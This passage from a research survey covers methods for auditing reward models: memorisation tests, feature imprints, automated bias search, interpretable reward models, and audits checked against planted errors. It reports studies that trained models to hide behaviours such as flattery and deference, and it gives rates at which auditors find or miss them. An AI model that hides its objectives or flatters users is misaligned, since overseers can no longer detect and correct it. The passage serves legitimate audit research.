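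$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair left out})$$

where "correct" means that the reward model ranks the pair as the rater did. Suppose a rater preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If reward models trained on that pair rank it correctly 90% of the time and the others 30% of the time, its memorisation is 60 points.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that pairs like this one were typical of what reward models in PRISM memorised. On new pairs, the models tended to favour longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They learned the exceptions to this pattern one by one, so an auditor who tested them on their own training comparisons would see the exceptions handled properly and might miss the general preference for length and compliance.

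In PRISM, where answers came from 21 language models, memorisation depended most on which model had written each answer. The reward models seem to have learned to recognise the writing of the language models that people usually preferred. In Community Alignment, the reward models predicted the choices of less-educated raters much worse when those raters were left out of training. Almost all of these raters had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues treat the effect as an accident of how the data were collected. It could also mean that these raters wanted something different, in which case the reward model is failing to learn a real preference.

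A leaning in raters' labels does not always become a general rule in the learned reward. Some raters preferred answers that accepted the user's framing without question, but the reward models were much worse at predicting these choices on pairs they had not seen.

The analysis relies on statistical associations, and its estimates are noisy because each pair has five held-out runs. A smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Auditors should test the reward model on raters and language model outputs that were absent from its training.

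### Finding features worth testing

Counterfactual pairs can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), offers a way to screen many features at once. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each dialogue in Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons for 19 features. They called helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features, because the training was meant to reward them, and the other 17, such as eloquence, "spoiler" features. They then fitted

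$$r = \alpha + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_\tau + \varepsilon$$

where r is the reward, α is a constant for each prompt, and t is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it does not. The coefficient β, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how much the reward rises when the feature is present and the others stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared a reward model before and after training on comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore already rewarded eloquence before this training, though people who labelled the earlier data may have caused that. Someone who audited only the final version could have wrongly attributed the reward for eloquence to the crowdworkers. The imprints are still correlations, and a feature that GPT-4 Turbo did not mark can distort them.

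After training, the reward model still gave a higher score to the answer the rater had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched their ranking both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Some of these disagreements may be raters' mistakes that the reward model avoided, and others may be mistakes that language models share. Telling them apart would require pairs where the correct answer is known.

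Language models can also suggest the features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used one to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours answers with unnecessary spacing and answers with invented facts. The preference for spacing is very likely a learner's shortcut, since raters have no obvious reason to want it. The preference for invented facts could be an error absorbed from raters, who may reward claims they cannot check. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's scores and discards those that fail a counterfactual test. From 50 pairs of answers it produced six candidate biases, including preferences for redundant detail, prestigious language and doubt expressed in numbers.

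Other researchers look inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that redescribes a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, chosen from a very large set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built reward models that compute their score directly from such features:

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

Here z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. Inactive features contribute nothing, so an auditor can list the features that produced a given score. GPT-4o described each feature based on texts that activated it. For example, one feature responded to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. Changing the weights of some safety features shifted the rewards for safety-related answers but left the rewards for other answers nearly unchanged.

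*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar encoder to find attributes, such as length or confidence, that an existing reward model is sensitive to. It then edits only that model's final layer. Across five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

These tools show what a reward model responds to, but not whether people want it to respond that way. A positive weight on confident language would look the same whether the raters favoured confidence or the learner picked it up by accident. The descriptions can also be wrong, because a language model writes them from a limited number of examples. An auditor can treat each described feature as a hypothesis to test with counterfactual pairs, raters and known answers.

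Some reward models score qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity separately, then combine the scores. Helpful answers are usually also correct, clear and polite, so a score labelled "helpfulness" may be tracking any of these. An auditor can check by making pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness but are equally correct, clear and polite. If the label is right, the helpfulness score should differ more within each pair than the other scores do.

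### Preferences that nobody could put into words

Some of what a reward model learns may have no short description. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much. They gathered 317 million real judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as decisions to accept a research paper, prizes for stories and votes for jokes. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three sources of predictions:

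- programs that check something definite, such as whether code passes its tests
- those programs together with written criteria that a language model applies
- a model trained directly on the texts and judgements

The difference between the last two is the part of people's shared preference that the written criteria missed. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the programs and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The difference tended to be larger where more people took part in judging.

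A gap could also appear because the search for criteria was incomplete. Spangher and colleagues therefore estimated the value of the criteria they had not found, partly from how often their last round of searching produced new ones. An auditor looking for biases could use the same idea to decide when to stop. If 4 of the last 40 suggestions were new, the next has about a 10% chance of being new. This estimate covers only biases that the search method can suggest.

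The unexplained part of a preference may be a taste that people share but cannot describe, or a prejudice they share without noticing. The model trained directly on judgements predicted human choices better than the written criteria did, which is consistent with either. Spangher and colleagues also found that emphasising the written criteria made a model lose some of the unwritten preference. An auditor who removes everything unexplained could therefore remove things people want.

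An auditor can use questions with known answers to find an error without knowing its cause. In the example of the 100 false beliefs, the auditor can count how many mistakes reward model A shares with its raters before knowing whether tone, vocabulary or something else explains them. This method doesn't work for judging whether a story is gripping, because there are no questions with known answers to test against.

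### Planting an error to test the audit

If an audit finds nothing, the reward may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Developers can estimate how often auditors miss errors by planting some and asking auditors who do not know what they are to look for them. For a reward model, developers could reverse the labels on one kind of comparison, train on the altered data, and check that the scores have changed as intended. They also need to include reward models with no planted error to measure false alarms.

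*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* includes a test of this kind. The researchers inserted biases and checked whether their search recovered them. Most published tests instead use chat systems with planted behaviours. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published one in 2025 on auditing language models for hidden objectives, and later researchers adopted some of its methods.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or giving in to users, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI auditor based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

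With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the system to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the system's internals did less well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools revealed useful evidence that the auditor failed to use.

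The auditor's success also depended on which behaviour was planted. In ordinary conversation, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could read transcripts from a different automated test, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. Deference to users is close to the sycophancy that reward models may absorb from raters, so an audit that is good at finding other faults may still miss sycophancy.

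Detection also depends on how the developers plant the error. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor did best on systems that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On those systems, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. The auditor did much worse on systems that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Reversed labels are examples, so the 80% figure is probably too optimistic for errors absorbed from raters.

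Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about race, gender and age in systems that answer medical questions. An AI auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. It did better when the system's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). Most reward models output only a number, so an auditor has no written reasoning to examine. The researchers also found that some training methods damaged the systems' other abilities, and that this damage was related to how visible the bias was. They recommend checking that a system with a planted error otherwise behaves like the original.

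Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates do not penalize wrong guesses, and few studies report false alarms. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers planted a fondness for owls in one system and for the drink Fanta in another. In about 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it reported nothing else.

Running an audit many times and accepting any positive result would make this worse. If each session has a 25% chance of a false alarm and the sessions are independent, ten sessions have a 94% chance of producing at least one. The researchers instead count how many sessions report the same bias. But the nuclear-energy finding also kept recurring, perhaps because the original system had a mild tendency toward it. Auditing the system as it was before the error was planted would show how often the finding appears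 without that error.

An audit's value depends on how often it detects real errors and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one reward model in ten has a certain error, and an audit reports the error in 58% of the models that have it and 25% of those that don't. These figures come from different experiments and are only illustrative. Of 1,000 reward models, 100 have the error and the audit finds 58 of them, but it also raises 225 false alarms among the other 900, so only about one report in five is correct. Of the 717 models that pass the audit, 42 still have the error.

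Planted errors can also test whether auditors identify the right cause. Developers could create an absorbed error in one reward model by reversing labels to favour confident wrong answers. They could create a shortcut in another by selecting training pairs in which the better answer happens to contain more bullet points. Auditors would then use the three-way comparison to say which fault came from the labels. Published audits mostly measure whether auditors find a planted behaviour, not whether they identify its cause.
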